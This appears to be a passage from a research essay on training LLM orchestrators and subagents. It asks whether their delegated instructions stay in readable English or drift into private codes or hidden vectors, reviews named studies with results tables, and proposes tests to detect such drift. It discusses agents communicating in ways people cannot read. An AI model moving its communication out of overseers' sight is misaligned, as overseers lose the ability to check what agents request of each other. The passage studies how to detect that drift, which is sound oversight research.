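The published subtasks are in ordinary English. Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but did not use strategies such as having one worker verify another's answer. Near the end of training, it used planners, wrote more targeted instructions, told workers to share their reasoning, and asked later workers to check and refine earlier answers. In one example, it asked one worker to develop an algorithm and another to implement it in Python, as a person might. But these are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure readability during training.

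The language may also have stayed ordinary because the prompt contained four example plans with English subtasks, training lasted only 200 updates, and the reward depended little on the wording. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without subtasks. It chose only the workers and what each could see, and every worker got the same instruction to solve the user's question.

| Benchmark | With subtasks | Without subtasks | Standard error (with subtasks) |
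|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.33 | 88.50 | 0.58 |
| MMLU | 93.14 | 92.75 | 0.36 |
| RLPR | 42.63 | 41.95 | 0.65 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.29 | 58.62 | 2.01 |

On the first three benchmarks, the subtasks added less than a point, close to the measurement error. They mattered more on LiveCodeBench, whose programming problems have many constraints. When the wording hardly affects the reward, training puts little pressure on it, so the Conductor's readable subtasks are only moderate evidence that freezing the workers keeps language readable when that pressure is strong.

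Two published examples also show that subtasks written in good English may not match the task. In one, the question is whether the letters a and b are ever adjacent in a string, but the subtasks are about counting the ways to transform one string into another. The final code also addresses the transformation problem, so the paper probably prints the wrong question. Someone who saw only the subtasks could not notice the mismatch.

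Changing the workers provides more direct evidence, because instructions that work for several workers cannot depend much on a code that only one of them knows. When Nielsen and colleagues assigned GPT-5 to every step, the average over three benchmarks fell from 72.9 to 69.8, still slightly above GPT-5 alone at 68.6. They also trained a version with a different random subset of workers for each question, which beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when it used only the open models. ParaManager also kept its lead when larger models that it had never used replaced its workers.

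### Learning from a subagent's complaints

A frozen subagent can also say when an instruction is unclear. Feng and colleagues use such messages both to repair a subtask while it runs and to train the orchestrator. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends a subgoal, background information, a set of tools and a step budget.
2. If the subagent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, it pauses and sends its status, a request and the evidence for that request.
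3. The orchestrator changes the subgoal, information, tools or budget, and the subagent resumes with its history intact. The orchestrator can also stop it.
4. During training, the original language model reads the exchange and judges whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. An ambiguous subgoal counts, but a user who changed the task halfway does not.
5. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a hint. A frozen copy of the orchestrator that sees the hint acts as a teacher, and the orchestrator learns to make similar choices without seeing it.

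In one run, the task was to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland in Wikipedia as it stood on 1 January 2021. The subagent searched repeatedly but found only newer figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator added a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's history, and the subagent then found the figure.

The training loss combines the final reward R with the hints:

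$$L=-R\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\lambda\sum_{t\in F}KL\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s_t,h_t)\big)$$

The first sum reinforces every decision in a successful run. The second covers only the set F of decisions the model judged faulty, where h is the hint and π⁺ is the teacher. A single instruction can therefore receive its own correction, whereas a reward for the whole run treats good and bad instructions alike. Because the teacher is a frozen language model, the second term resembles the penalty in Korbak and colleagues' formula, though it applies only to decisions in F.

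Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator in this way and tested it on GAIA, which is a set of research tasks, and on GAIA2, where circumstances change while the agent works.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert runs only | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then final reward | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then hints | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

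Adding the hints to the final reward raised scores by 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 on GAIA2. Within GAIA2, scores rose by nearly 8 points on tasks about adapting to changes and about timing, but fell by about 3 points on execution tasks.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to training for faithfulness, since an instruction that a subagent misunderstands can lead to a correction. The method depends on the model that assigns blame, which might blame the instruction for a weak subagent's failure. Feng and colleagues also measured only success, not whether people found the instructions clearer.

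### Training both levels together

Training the subagents can improve results. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent and a subagent as two separate models, which did better on three benchmarks of research and web browsing than training only the main agent. The subagent may have become better at searching, or the two models may have adapted to each other. The comparison does not separate these explanations.

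How much room the two levels have to invent a code depends on what the subagent's reward measures:

| System | Which models learn | Subagent's reward | Besides pretraining, what ties instructions to ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Orchestrator | None | Frozen workers |
| Feng and colleagues | Orchestrator | None | Frozen subagents and their feedback |
| Hong and colleagues | Two separate models | Format, final answer, judge's score | A judge of each subtask |
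| Xu and colleagues | One model in every role | Final result | Nothing in the reward |

In Hong and colleagues' system, a subagent earns 0.1 for a correctly formatted reply, 0.4 if the final answer is correct, and up to 0.5 from a language model that judges its work on the subtask. Suppose the two agents developed a code in which "find the founder" meant "find the headquarters". A subagent that followed the code would earn 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 if the final answer was right and the judge gave it nothing. A subagent that found the founder would earn 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 with full marks from the judge, even if the final answer was wrong. Hong and colleagues chose these weights to balance the risk of noisy credit against the risk that subagents pursue useless local goals, but the judge's score also rewards the subagent for following the ordinary meaning of the instruction.

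Xu and colleagues' subagents have no such judge, and their training objective has no penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Their system scored 40.0% on WideSearch, compared with 31.2% before training and 28.1% for a trained single agent. Training the agents together helped, but the scores do not show what happened to the instructions.

*HiMAC* (2026) also trains one model as both planner and executor. It scores each plan by the return the current executor earns with it, so a misleading plan would score well if the executor had learned to use it. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shares one set of parameters among all agents. Sharing parameters makes a code easier to adopt in one respect, because a single update can change both how the model writes a word and how it reads that word.

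When both levels are trained, they don't always share a reward. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewards a supervisor for its reasoning process as well as its outcome, and tests supervised fine-tuning of the subagents. Training signals for individual messages are rarer. Of the 84 works Zhang reviewed, only two use them, and only one of those estimates what would have happened with a different message.

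### Hidden vectors instead of text

Agents can also exchange hidden vectors, the lists of numbers a network computes before it chooses a word. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536. Vectors also let the subagent's gradient flow back into the orchestrator. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked this path in FeUdal Networks to keep the manager's goals meaningful.

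If an orchestrator sends its subagent vectors instead of text and both are trained, the language model's prior can't keep the meaning of the messages from drifting, because it assigns probabilities only to text. The orchestrator could multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and the subagent could undo it, leaving the behaviour unchanged. If both are frozen copies of one model, the vectors keep the meaning that model gives them, but a person still needs a decoder to read them.

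None of the orchestrators above communicates this way, so the evidence on readability is indirect. Like Director's decoded pictures, a sentence decoded from a vector could mislead a reader. It might be fluent but omit the part of the vector that the subagent uses.

### Does language settle the matter?

The argument that language keeps delegated subtasks readable is that a private code would be hard to develop and less useful. The orchestrator and subagents would have to change together, and by the prior-times-reward formula, a code that earns no extra reward stays improbable under even a small penalty for departing from the prior. Subagents also read web pages, and the orchestrator reads the user's question, so words must keep their ordinary meaning elsewhere. The strongest reason is that ordinary language can already describe subtasks that nobody has seen before. Jiang and colleagues' worker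 followed new instructions far better when they were sentences than when they were vectors, so a code that replaced sentences would probably generalise worse.

The opposing argument is that pretraining only sets the starting point. Several of these systems train without any penalty for drifting from ordinary English, and their runs are short. Lee and colleagues' translation networks also started with ordinary English but still drifted away from it.

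Instructions can also drift in meaning while their wording stays ordinary. Suppose subagents asked for a company's founder learn to return the founding year too, because it often helps. The orchestrator can then stop asking for the year. Its instruction is still normal English, so a penalty based on the prior would hardly change, but an outside model given the same instruction would return only the name. After many such changes, a person reading the instructions would know only part of what each one requests.

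The second case seems stronger for systems that train both levels only on the final result, because the main defence doesn't catch incomplete instructions there. The first case is stronger for frozen subagents, since an instruction that leaves out something essential tends to fail.

### A test that would decide

An experimenter could settle much of this by changing one side of the exchange after training. Each change tests something different:

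- Swap an instruction with one from another subtask. If the result stays the same, the subagent is ignoring its instruction, perhaps because it can work out the job from other information.
- Paraphrase the instruction without changing its content. If performance drops, the subagent depends on the exact wording.
- Replace the subagent with a model that has the same tools but did not train with the orchestrator. If performance drops, the instructions may rely on shared habits.

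The last result needs a control, because an outside model may simply be worse at searching. The experimenter can measure that by giving both subagents instructions from the orchestrator as it was before joint training. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| Instructions written by | Trained subagent | Outside model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator before joint training | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
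| Orchestrator after joint training | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The outside model's weaker skills account for 8 points of the loss, and the other 12 come from something that the two levels learned together. With 400 independent tasks for each of the four figures, the standard error of that 12-point difference is about 5 points, so detecting a smaller effect would require more tasks. Running the same tasks in every condition should also make smaller effects easier to detect.

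Hong and colleagues already trained most of the necessary models. Pairing their jointly trained main agent with the frozen subagent from their comparison would need no further training. Hu and colleagues made the same check in Hanabi by pairing agents from separate training runs. It can reveal a private convention that can't be seen in the scores training partners get together.

The experimenter should also show people the instructions and ask them to predict what the subagent will return. If the outside model succeeds but people predict badly, the instructions may rely on conventions that language models share but people don't.

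The experimenter would need to repeat the test at checkpoints throughout a long run, because both cases predict a small loss after a short one. One long run would use subagents that learn only from the final result, and another would add a judge of each subtask. If the extra loss stayed near zero in both runs, pretrained language would be enough to prevent drift. If it grew only without the judge, language would be delaying the drift that the judge prevents.
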